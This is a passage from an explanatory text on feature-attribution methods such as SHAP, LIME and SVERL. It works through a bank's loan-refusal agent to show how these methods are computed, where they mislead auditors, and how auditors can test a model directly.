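The formula requires the agent's score for an applicant whose card use is "absent". Every applicant has some level of card use, so somebody has to choose a value to stand for "absent". The calculation above used low card use, no missed payments and an old address. These values make up the *baseline*, with which the method compares the applicant.

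The shares change if the baseline changes. Suppose the developers compare her with somebody who also missed payments but has low card use. That person scores 0.30, which leaves 0.50 to explain. All of it goes to high card use, and the missed payments get zero because both people have them. Both sets of numbers are correct. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, therefore interpret attributions as contrasts that explain why this applicant scored higher than a chosen reference group. A bank that explains a refusal could sensibly compare the applicant with people it approved, and the auditor should check that it did.

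A baseline of zeros can be especially misleading because zero is often an arbitrary value. Chen and colleagues show this with two equivalent linear models applied to the same man. His sex gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if they code men as 1.

Developers often average over many reference people to avoid relying on one. Suppose 70% of the bank's reference applicants have neither missed payments nor high card use, 20% have only missed payments and 10% have only high card use. Their average score is 0.15. The applicant's shares become 0.34 for missed payments and 0.31 for high card use, so the gap between them nearly disappears, although the agent is the same.

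Chen and colleagues call the values this average produces *marginal* Shapley values. The developers fill in the absent facts from randomly chosen people, regardless of the facts that are present, so they may test combinations that rarely occur in reality. For *conditional* Shapley values, they fill in the absent facts only from people who resemble the applicant in the facts that are present. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but suggested the marginal calculation as an approximation, since the conditional one is hard to estimate.

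An auditor has to know which version the bank used, because the two versions can give different values for an input that the model doesn't use. Suppose every applicant with a new address has also missed payments, and nobody else has. The address then carries the same information as the missed payments, so its conditional Shapley value is just as large, even though changing the address never changes the score. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model for diabetes that used only three of its ten inputs, and the conditional method gave the other seven non-zero attributions. In a discrimination case, such a result could lead someone to falsely accuse the bank of using a forbidden input in its model.

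Chen and colleagues point out that conditional values can still help reveal whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through inputs that correlate with it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither marginal nor conditional values are right in general and that the choice depends on the application. An auditor needs marginal values to find out whether the agent itself reads the address. Conditional values are more relevant if she suspects that refusals depend indirectly on where people live.

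### Why these shares and no others

Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with a theorem. Once somebody has defined *v*, only one way of sharing out the score has certain desirable properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the shares and the starting score add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** an input that is missing from the case gets no share.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall.
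- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same amount in every combination get equal shares.

Lundberg and Lee thought symmetry was redundant because consistency implied it. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, disproves this with a rule that always removes the inputs in one fixed order. If the bank always removed missed payments first, missed payments would get 0.60 and high card use would get 0.10. This rule satisfies the first three properties, but it can give two identical inputs different shares. He also corrects the weights in the original theorem's formula and proves a repaired version of the theorem, so the central result still holds.

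The theorem gives only limited support to a particular SHAP chart. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that *v* can be defined in many ways for the same model, and that each definition has its own unique Shapley values, so uniqueness is little help in choosing between them. Splitting the combination's 0.40 equally is also a convention, and a reasonable one, but the two shares of 0.20 don't correspond to anything inside the agent.

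### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Three facts produce eight combinations, but thirty produce more than a billion. The model would have to score each combination against every reference applicant. Practical versions of SHAP avoid this in two main ways.

*KernelSHAP* uses the same kind of regression as LIME with different weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear fit returns exactly the Shapley values if a copy with |*z*′| of its *M* inputs present has the weight

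π(*z*′) = (*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, |*z*′|) · |*z*′| · (*M* − |*z*′|) ],

where C(*M*, |*z*′|) is the number of ways to choose that many inputs. With ten inputs, a copy that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while a copy that keeps five has about 0.0014. LIME gives little weight to a nearly empty copy because it is far from the case, whereas KernelSHAP gives it as much as a nearly full one. For the full and the empty copy the weight is infinite, which forces the fitted model to match both outputs exactly. The gap between 0.76 and 0.80 in the LIME example therefore can't occur.

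This still requires every combination, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a random sample of them. Its results are estimates that differ somewhat between calculations and approach the true Shapley values as the sample grows. An auditor can repeat the calculation to see how much the estimates vary. On the long texts that a language-model agent reads, the number of model runs required becomes a serious problem.

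*TreeSHAP* works only for decision trees and for models that add up the outputs of many trees. It uses the structure of the trees to track the proportion of all combinations that would reach each leaf, so it doesn't have to check each combination separately. According to *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), the number of steps grows with *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the largest number of leaves in any tree and *D* the maximum depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is on the order of 230,000 steps.

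"TreeSHAP" can refer to either of two algorithms. As Chen and colleagues explain, interventional TreeSHAP computes marginal Shapley values exactly for a given set of reference cases. Path-dependent TreeSHAP approximates conditional Shapley values from the proportions of training cases that took each branch, and the approximation is biased. An auditor needs to know which algorithm was used, so a validation report that mentions only "TreeSHAP" is incomplete.

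### The same shares, different decisions

The bank refuses the applicant if her score reaches a threshold, but the shares of 0.40 and 0.30 don't depend on where that threshold is. She would score 0.20 without the missed payments and 0.30 without the high card use. If the threshold is 0.50, removing either fact would reverse the decision. If it is 0.25, only removing the missed payments would.

The difference matters for the kind of explanation the Court of Justice was willing to accept in CK's case. The statement "If you had used less of your card limit, we would have approved the loan" is true with the first threshold and false with the second, but a SHAP chart of the score looks the same in both cases.

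The developers could instead compute Shapley values for the decision itself, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) found that even the sign of an attribution and the choice of the most important input can depend on whether one explains a probability, its log-odds or the final decision. In the loan case, the new shares differ between the thresholds 0.50 and 0.25, but they are the same for 0.50 and 0.15.

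| Refusal starts at | Shares of the score (missed payments, card use) | Shares of the decision (missed payments, card use) | Without missed payments | Without high card use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.5, 0.5 | Approved | Approved |
| 0.25 | 0.40, 0.30 | 1, 0 | Approved | Refused |
| 0.15 | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.5, 0.5 | Refused | Refused |

With a threshold of 0.15, the applicant would have to remove both facts to change the decision, yet each fact's share of the decision is the same as when removing either one would be enough.

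A feature can even have a positive share when removing it would raise the score. For a user study, Lundberg and Lee invented a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. If a patient has both symptoms, each gets a share of +1, the average of the +5 it adds when counted first and the −3 it adds when counted second. But if the fever went away, the score would rise from 2 to 5. The participants' own division of the credit agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods, which suggests that people find Shapley's rules natural, but the shares still don't show what would happen without the fever.

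*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods like SHAP have this difficulty in general, and recommends repeatedly querying the model about the change in question. For the loan, that means removing the high card use and checking whether the agent still refuses.

### Where an attribution is enough

A correctly computed SHAP value establishes an input's share of the difference between the model's output for a case and a chosen baseline, when Shapley's rules divide that difference among the listed inputs. A LIME coefficient establishes less. It is a slope in the simple model that best imitated the black box on a particular set of altered copies of the case, with particular weights. Neither establishes that an input should have counted, or that it causes the predicted outcome, for example that missed payments cause defaults.

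An input that never changes the model's output always gets a marginal Shapley value of zero. So if an exact calculation gives the address a clearly non-zero value, the output must depend on the address in at least some of the combinations tested. A value of zero doesn't prove that the output doesn't depend on the address, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Attribution is therefore much better suited to finding suspicious inputs to investigate than to clearing them.

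Ribeiro and his co-authors describe a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. This would have been very hard to notice from the predictions alone, but easy to see in a list of influential inputs. They also examined a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy. LIME highlighted the word "Posting", which came from the message headers. It appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist class. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects. A version trained without many such words did worse on the original test but reached 69.0% on the web pages. The attribution revealed a defect that was not visible in the original accuracy figure, and the test on new data confirmed it.

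In another experiment, the same researchers deliberately trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students could reach the right conclusion by seeing which part of the picture the classifier relied on, without knowing each part's exact share.

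Attribution also works well as a summary of a model with a moderate number of clearly defined inputs, such as a bank's credit scorecard. A validator can compute Shapley values for thousands of past applications, rank the inputs by average absolute Shapley value, and plot how each input's Shapley value changes with the input. If higher income raises the refusal score over some range of incomes, the plot will probably show it, and the validator can ask the developers why. The summary is useful for this purpose even if an individual Shapley value might mislead the applicant.

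The same figures can help after the model goes into service. A bank may wait years to learn whether a four-year loan goes bad, so it can't yet check the accuracy of recent decisions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes monitoring the distribution of attributions in the meantime. If the address accounted for 2% of total attribution in March and 15% in June, the validator would know to examine that input first, even though nobody could yet tell whether the new decisions were worse.

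## When does an attribution mislead the person who checks it?

An auditor who sees an unexpected input in a SHAP or LIME chart can investigate it further. The chart can mislead when someone treats it as the answer, for example by telling an applicant that a higher income would not have helped because income had an attribution of zero. That conclusion can be false even if the software made no mistake.

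### What a zero can hide

Suppose a model has a single input *x*, which is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1 in the reference data. Because *x* is the only input, its Shapley value is the model's output for the case minus the model's average output.

Suppose a model is *f*(*x*) = *x*. Its average output is 0.5, so *x* gets an attribution of 0 when *x* = 0.5. Yet raising *x* would still raise the output by the same amount.

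Now let the model be *f*(*x*) = 1 − 2|*x* − 0.5|, which rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. Its average is also 0.5. A case at *x* = 0.6 has an output of 0.8 and an attribution of +0.3. Someone who reads "+0.3" as advice to increase *x* and raises it to 0.7 will lower the output to 0.6.

Both attributions correctly compare the case with the average, but they don't describe how the output changes around the case. The average also depends on the model's outputs for all other cases. Suppose someone changes the first model to return 0 whenever *x* is above 0.8. The average drops to 0.32, and the attribution at *x* = 0.5 rises from 0 to 0.18, although the model's outputs near 0.5 haven't changed.

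Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of the eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Liu and others took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and his co-authors prove that the problem extends beyond the two small models and is general for any attribution method with two properties.

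- **Completeness:** this is local accuracy under another name, with the average output over the baseline as the starting score.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the case.

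The theorem models reading an attribution as a statistical test. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the approval score rises or falls as income increases slightly from its present value. Her starting hypothesis is that it rises, and the alternative is that it falls. She may use any rule based only on the attributions, such as "reject the hypothesis if the attribution is negative", and the rule may involve chance, such as a coin toss. Two probabilities measure how good her rule is. *Specificity* is the probability that she keeps the hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability that she rejects it when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case values over all the models she considers possible.

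An auditor who ignores the chart and tosses a coin has a specificity of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.5. If she always rejects, she has 0 and 1. Whatever the odds, blind guessing gives two numbers that add up to 1. The theorem states that with a complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

so no rule for reading the attributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof generalises the trick of altering a model far from the case. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the case and any chosen attribution value. They can therefore build one model whose score rises with income there and another whose score falls, and give income the same attribution in both. A rule based only on the attribution must give the same result for both models.

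The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around the case, and the baseline must include values outside the range that the auditor is asking about. The proof is for continuous inputs but would also work for inputs with more than a few distinct values. It does not cover a yes-or-no fact such as "has missed payments". Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

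For linear models, the usual attribution methods correctly identify how the output responds to each input, but a person can read a linear model without SHAP. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, makes the broader complaint that the methods have useful guarantees in simple settings, where people hardly need an explanation, and lose them for deep networks with many inputs.

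The result covers the worst case, so it does not imply that SHAP usually misleads. It is also consistent with the earlier point that a clearly non-zero marginal Shapley value proves that the output depends on the input in some of the combinations tested. Those combinations may differ greatly from the applicant's actual data.

### How ordinary networks did

Bilodeau and colleagues show in theory that SHAP attributions can also mislead for very simple models, which partly answers the objection that nobody trains the strange models in their proof. They consider the models *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x* at *x* = 1, with *n* fixed at 2 or more and *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the average of *xⁿ* over the baseline is between 0.5 and 1, the attribution and the model's slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the models.

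They also tested normally trained networks on eight standard datasets. Five were tables (wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, proteins in *E. coli* and the ages of abalone, a kind of sea snail), and three contained images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 test cases. To see how each network actually behaved, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. They then used the attributions to infer whether raising or lowering the input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

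SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME, the plain slope of the output, and SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over slightly noisy copies of the case, use only the neighbourhood of the case. These three methods did much better on some tabular datasets but failed on others. On images, none of the methods clearly beat guessing. The results were similar when the researchers limited the variation to anywhere from 1% to 50% of an input's range.

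These experiments are strong evidence against using SHAP to advise someone whether to raise or lower an input. They are weaker evidence about one particular change, such as clearing a credit file completely, because the tests summarised the outputs over 20 values around the case. Someone asking about the total difference between an applicant and a reference group would want completeness.

### Repeated runs and rival methods

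LIME's coefficients, like KernelSHAP's estimates, vary when the calculation is repeated on the same case. Halving this random error takes roughly four times as many altered copies of the case. If the order of the top inputs changes when an auditor repeats the calculation, the order is not worth reporting.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, increased the number of copies until the explanations stopped changing noticeably. They settled on 3,000 for data in tables, 500 for news sentences and 100 for photographs. Using more copies can therefore fix this kind of instability, but it takes more computation. Chaduvula and colleagues also report stable rankings from attribution methods on an ordinary classification task, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order.

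Using more copies doesn't remove disagreement between methods. Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on slopes, using four datasets and several kinds of model. One dataset, with seven inputs, came from COMPAS, an American tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, which had twenty inputs. On news sentences, for most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words had the same rank in both explanations.

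Some measures of agreement between explanations give misleadingly high scores when there are few inputs. A popular one is the percentage of the top five inputs that two explanations share. Any two lists of five chosen from the seven COMPAS inputs must share at least three, so the lowest possible score is 60%, and two random lists would average about 71%. An auditor therefore needs to know how many inputs there were to interpret the score.

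Agreement between attribution methods also depends on how developers divide the input. When Krishna and colleagues cut photographs into a few meaningful regions, LIME's and KernelSHAP's rankings of the regions had a correlation of 0.90. When they compared Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad pixel by pixel, the correlation was 0.001.

LIME and SHAP measure different things, so they can both be correct and still rank different inputs first. But if a bank computes several explanations and files only one, its choice can affect which inputs the auditor thinks mattered most. The auditor should ask for all of the explanations and for the bank's reason for filing the one it did.

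### Inputs that move together

When inputs are correlated, marginal and conditional SHAP can disagree, as they did about the new address earlier. Suppose half of a bank's existing applicants have an overdraft and pay a monthly overdraft fee, and the other half have neither. Two versions of the bank's agent both give the first half a refusal score of 0.8 and the second half a score of 0.2. Version A uses only the overdraft, and version B uses only the fee.

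| Attribution for an applicant with both | Overdraft | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, marginal SHAP | 0.30 | 0 |
| Version B, marginal SHAP | 0 | 0.30 |
| Either version, conditional SHAP | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Marginal SHAP, sometimes called interventional SHAP, can distinguish the versions, but conditional SHAP can't. The marginal method runs each version on an applicant who has an overdraft but pays no fee, a combination that doesn't occur in the data.

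No applicant's decision currently depends on the difference, but if the bank abolishes the fee next year, version B will give every applicant with an overdraft a score of 0.2. An auditor could have foreseen this from the marginal values but not from the conditional ones. On the other hand, a developer who retrains the agent and gets version B instead of A will see the marginal chart flip completely, and may waste a week looking for a change in how applicants are treated when there has been none.

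Bilodeau and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and others published several simple cases like this one in 2020, in which exact SHAP values disagree with what people expect. Before an auditor relies on one version of SHAP, she can ask the developers which inputs nearly always change together and have them report those inputs as one group. The group's total is often more informative than how it is divided among the inputs. In the overdraft example, the total is 0.30 under either calculation.

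### A test from logic

Some critics reject standard SHAP altogether. Huang and Marques-Silva began this criticism in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), arguing that earlier writers had found practical pitfalls but no fundamental flaw. They compare SHAP with a standard from logic, based on the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee the output whatever values the other inputs take. An input is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set and *irrelevant* otherwise.

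*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, whose four combinations are equally common.

| | Second input = 0 | Second input = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First input = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| First input = 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the case to explain, both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. The output stays at 1 as long as the first input does, so the first input alone guarantees the result and the second is irrelevant.

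SHAP gives the opposite impression, because it assigns 0 to the first input, which settles the result, and 0.25 to the second. Each score is the input's average effect over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. The expected output starts at the average, 0.75. If the first input is added first, it raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1, and the second input then changes nothing. If the second input is added first, it raises the expected output by 0.5, to 1.25, and the first input then lowers it by 0.25. The first input's two effects therefore average 0, and the second's average 0.25.

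Létoffé and colleagues give another example, in which the input that decides the output gets 0 while an irrelevant one gets −0.5, and they show that similar failures occur in smooth models with continuous inputs. A complete reversal, in which every relevant input gets 0 and every irrelevant input gets a nonzero value, is harder to find in the smallest models and never happens with four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

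Their repair keeps Shapley's formula and changes the quantity it divides. A group of inputs is worth 1 if fixing those inputs guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the first input then gets 1 and the second gets 0. They compared a tool built on this idea, nuSHAP, with ordinary SHAP on eleven datasets, using a score that runs from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical top rankings. The average score was 0.84 on a small dataset of flower measurements, about a third on a census dataset, and zero on images of handwritten digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the tools is fair for the digits but too strong for the flowers.

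Defenders can reply that the two approaches measure different things. The 0.25 in the example correctly describes how the expected output changes as information about the inputs arrives, and SHAP was never presented as a way to identify guarantees. Low overlap with nuSHAP then shows only that the two answer different questions. Huang and Marques-Silva argue in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) that their definition of relevance follows one that logicians have used since the 1990s, and that further research should identify the models for which Shapley values provably don't mislead. Létoffé and colleagues quote He and Shaposhnik, who defend SHAP by pointing to its use in discoveries published in leading journals and to the original paper's more than 34,000 citations by May 2025, but answer that popularity can't establish rigour.

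The defenders are right that the definitions differ, but that doesn't help an applicant who reads "0" next to her income as "my income made no difference". The logical definition suits her question better, but it has two limitations. For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of cases, so it can miss an exception outside the sample. And when the output is a score, somebody has to decide how large a difference counts as a change.

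### What the model uses and what causes default

An attribution can describe the model accurately and still mislead someone about the world. *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation*, Sheh's slides on the website of the association of American insurance regulators, points out that SHAP uses only observations of how the model responds to hypothetical cases. For a lending model, it doesn't use any data on whether borrowers repay.

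Suppose an attribution correctly shows that high credit card use raised an agent's refusal score for an applicant. She uses this information by borrowing from her brother to pay off the card, then applies again. Her refusal score falls, but she owes as much as before and is no more likely to repay.

An attribution of zero can also mislead. Losing a job makes people miss loan payments, but an agent may ignore employment because recent account balances already carry most of the same information. A risk manager who sees a zero for employment and concludes that a recession wouldn't affect the loans has mistaken a fact about the agent for a fact about borrowers. To find out what causes default, he needs data on what happened to borrowers when their circumstances changed, which an explanation of the agent can't supply.

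### How people choose between charts

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which one method treated a bankruptcy as a factor in favour of refusal and another treated it as a factor against.

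The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions to another group of 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, and asked which they would rely on. When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by the model's slope, only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME or SHAP was the usual choice for tables.

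Choosing by intuition is the most worrying of these habits for an audit, because it would lead a reviewer to favour plausible explanations over faithful ones and to discard a chart that revealed something unexpected. One participant did treat a surprise as informative, and thought that a chart giving weight only to sensitive inputs such as age and race could be a sign of bias in the data.

Fourteen participants said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method for resolving them, and two proposed measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model. These are small numbers, but the group had more technical training than most auditors. Krishna and colleagues also cite two other studies. Kaur and others found that data scientists understood interpretability tools poorly and could not use them effectively to debug models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh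 and others found that supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes.

The students who spotted the snow behind the wolves in the LIME experiment described earlier did much better. They could see the defect, and they already knew what a wolf looks like. A reviewer of loan decisions has neither advantage, since it isn't obvious from a chart whether card use should count for 0.31 or 0.20.

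### Asking the model directly

Whoever supplies a model can also make its attributions look unobjectionable. An auditor therefore can't treat the supplier's charts as independent evidence, nor new charts computed on a copy that the supplier prepared for the audit. She needs to send her own test cases to the system that makes decisions about customers, using the version and settings that apply to them.

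This is also the remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for honest models: define the question precisely, then query the model repeatedly. Suppose the question is whether a score that should ignore an input changes by at least ε when the input moves by up to δ, and suppose the score can't change faster than *L* times the change in the input. With *n* randomly chosen test values, the chance of detecting a model that breaks the rule is at least

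1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ,

and a model that obeys the rule never fails the test. For a change in score of 0.01, an input that moves by 0.05 and *L* = 1, the bracket equals 0.6, so five queries give a 92% chance of detection. If ten inputs can change together, as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray might, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is why the auditor has to narrow the question first.

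Nobody can state a reliable *L* for an agent built on a language model, and the agent's output may vary between identical runs. The auditor can still compare refusal rates with two addresses to test whether the agent refuses this woman more often because of her address. If the true refusal rate is about 70%, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 9 percentage points after 50 runs with each address, so the auditor can't reliably distinguish a 10-point gap from chance. With 1,000 runs each, the standard error is about 2 points.

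The result will apply only to one applicant. To learn how the agent treats addresses in general, she would take several hundred past applications, change only the address in each, and count how many decisions change. The new addresses have to fit the rest of each application. If she moves a student to the most expensive street in the city and leaves his rent at 300 euros, the agent may respond to the contradiction rather than to the address.

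A gap that persists over enough runs is direct evidence that the address affects the decision, even if the bank reports a SHAP value of zero for it. Finding no gap is weaker evidence that the address has no effect, because it might matter only for applicants she didn't test, such as people without a credit history. With forty inputs, she can't test everything. An attribution chart may help her decide where to begin, but she should also test some inputs that it ranks near the bottom.

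## What is there to explain in an agent trained by reinforcement learning?

Suppose the bank's reinforcement-learning agent receives an application and asks for a payslip instead of deciding. The request earns the bank nothing that day and takes some staff time. It makes sense only because the payslip may later prevent a bad loan, and an auditor can't see that by comparing the application with the action.

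Developers train such an agent to maximise its *return*, the sum of all its rewards from now on:

*G*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + γ*R*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*R*ₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Many agents also contain a *value function*, which estimates the average return from the current situation. The question "Which inputs counted?" can therefore be about which inputs influenced the action, the return that the agent went on to obtain, or the estimate of that return.

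*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes an agent that plans the shortest route through a city. At one junction, it turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, and both routes are equally short. The sign fully explains the turn but has no effect on the length of the journey.

### Three quantities to divide

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) develops this distinction into SVERL, a framework that applies Shapley's formula separately to behaviour, outcomes and predictions. To use the formula for each of them, we must specify what happens in a state *s* (the full set of inputs at one moment) when the agent knows only a subset *C* of those inputs.

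- **Behaviour:** SVERL divides the probability that the agent takes action *a*. When only *C* is known, this is the average E[π(*S*, *a*) | *S*_C = *s*_C] over all states that share the known inputs with *s*.
- **Outcome:** SVERL divides the expected return from *s*. When only *C* is known, the agent acts on the averaged probabilities whenever it is in *s* and follows its usual policy everywhere else. The return under this modified policy μ is E_μ[*G*ₜ | *S*ₜ = *s*].
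- **Prediction:** SVERL divides the estimated return. When only *C* is known, this is the average estimate E[*v̂*(*S*) | *S*_C = *s*_C] over the states that share the known inputs.

The averages weight each state by how often the agent visits it. Like conditional SHAP, they can give credit to an input that the policy doesn't use. In one of the 2025 paper's examples, a vehicle follows the arrows on road signs that also show the distance to its destination. It passes only two signs, and either the arrow or the distance is enough to tell them apart, so each input gets a share of 0.25 in the decision to turn.

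Beechey and colleagues prefer these averages but also allow a marginal version, which would give the distance a share of zero.

### A robot that always takes the same road

A delivery robot has one input, its battery reading, which is equally likely to be full or low. The robot always takes the same road. Its estimated value is 10 with a full battery and 4 with a low one. Suppose the battery is low.

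The robot takes the road with probability 1 whether or not it has the reading, so the reading's share of the behaviour is 1 − 1 = 0. Without the reading, the estimated value would be 7, the average of 10 and 4. The reading lowers the estimate to 4, so its share of the prediction is 4 − 7 = −3.

To find the share of the outcome, we hide the reading whenever the robot is in the low-battery state. The robot then acts on the average of its policy over both states, so it takes the road with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. In the other state it follows its usual policy. The modified policy is therefore identical to the original, so the return can't change. The share is 0 whether the robot obtains the estimated return of 4 (4 − 4 = 0) or only 2 (2 − 2 = 0).

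If an operator pointed to the −3 and claimed that the robot chose this road because its battery was low, the operator would be wrong. The −3 establishes little, since a second robot could have the same estimated values but drive to a charger first when its battery is low. For this second robot, the values are accurate. Without the charger, it would break down and obtain −2. If it didn't know its battery reading, it would go to the charger half the time and obtain 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1 on average.

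| Share of a low battery reading | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that always takes the same road | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Robot that goes to the charger first | 0.5 | 3 | −3 |

The prediction share is the same for a robot that ignores its battery and one that depends on it. For the second robot, the low reading predicts a lower return, but knowing the reading increases the robot's expected return by 3.

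Beechey and colleagues found the same pattern in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The agent guessed AA and learned that one letter was correct. This clue contributed positively to the agent's next guess and to its return, but negatively to the estimated return, because a clue of zero would have revealed the code at once.

A validator can't summarise many decisions by averaging these shares. With a full battery, the reading's prediction share is +3, which cancels the −3. Beechey and his co-authors prove that behaviour and prediction shares always average to zero over the states an agent visits. The validator would have to average their absolute values instead, or look at particular groups of states.

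### Earlier uses of SHAP

Before SVERL, developers had applied SHAP to agents that control traffic lights, power grids and drones. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues called earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning "incorrect or incomplete".

Some developers had explained the value function and treated the result as an explanation of the agent's performance. Beechey and his co-authors illustrate the problem using an agent that moves north from each of four squares, with expected returns of 8, 8, 9 and 9. In the first square, the explanation assigns a share of −0.5 to the agent's vertical position, although the agent would move north and obtain 8 whatever it knew.

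Dividing up the estimated return can also give no credit to features that matter. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a perfect agent always draws, so its estimated return is always zero and every square gets a share of zero, including the two squares whose opposing marks force the agent to block a line. SVERL's outcome shares are largest for those two squares.

Other developers had explained the action itself. SHAP averages a model's outputs, and that average is meaningless when the outputs are labels. If a developer codes "approve" as 0, "refuse" as 1 and "ask for a document" as 2, the average of "approve" and "ask for a document" is 1, the code for "refuse". Explaining the probability of each action avoids this problem, but developers must also report which states they averaged over. Beechey and colleagues criticise earlier work on traffic lights for leaving this out.

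Some of these calculations are valid, so "incorrect" is too harsh a word for them. The 2025 paper itself treats SHAP on a value function as a marginal version of its prediction shares. The mistake is to interpret the result as the reason for an action or for an agent's success. An auditor who receives a SHAP chart for such an agent should therefore ask which quantity it divides among the features.

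SVERL's numbers are also easy to misread. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and his co-authors accidentally swapped the shares of two coordinates in a taxi simulation and interpreted the swapped values. They later corrected the interpretation.

### Approximating the shares

With *n* inputs, an exact SVERL explanation requires evaluating 2ⁿ combinations of inputs, each averaged over the possible states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which replaces this calculation with trained neural networks.

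To explain behaviour, one network receives a state with some inputs masked and learns to predict the probability of an action. Many states look identical once masked, so its most accurate prediction is the average probability across them, which is what SVERL requires. A similar network learns the averages for predictions. To explain outcomes, a network learns the return that the agent would obtain if it lacked certain inputs in the state being explained. Another network then learns to output the Shapley values, using the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP.

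Beechey and Şimşek checked the outcome explanations against exact values in a Mastermind game with eight inputs and 53 states. The mean squared errors fell below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would matter to someone interpreting a share of 0.15. Errors in the first networks also made the final Shapley values less accurate.

For behaviour and predictions, Beechey and Şimşek could still compute exact values in a game with 15 inputs and over 100,000 states, and the errors were again low. Their largest game had 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states. Training converged reliably, but nobody can compute the exact values for comparison. They point out that the final network may have learned to explain the earlier networks' approximations instead of the agent. They have not yet tested the method on deployed systems or with users.

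FastSVERL also needs examples of the states that the agent visits. A bank can't put thousands of extra applicants through its agent to collect them, but it may have records from earlier versions of the agent. These records are *off-policy* data, because a different policy produced them. FastSVERL weights each record by the probability that the present policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy would take it. If the present agent would refuse an applicant with probability 0.8 and the old one refused with probability 0.4, the record of that refusal counts double.

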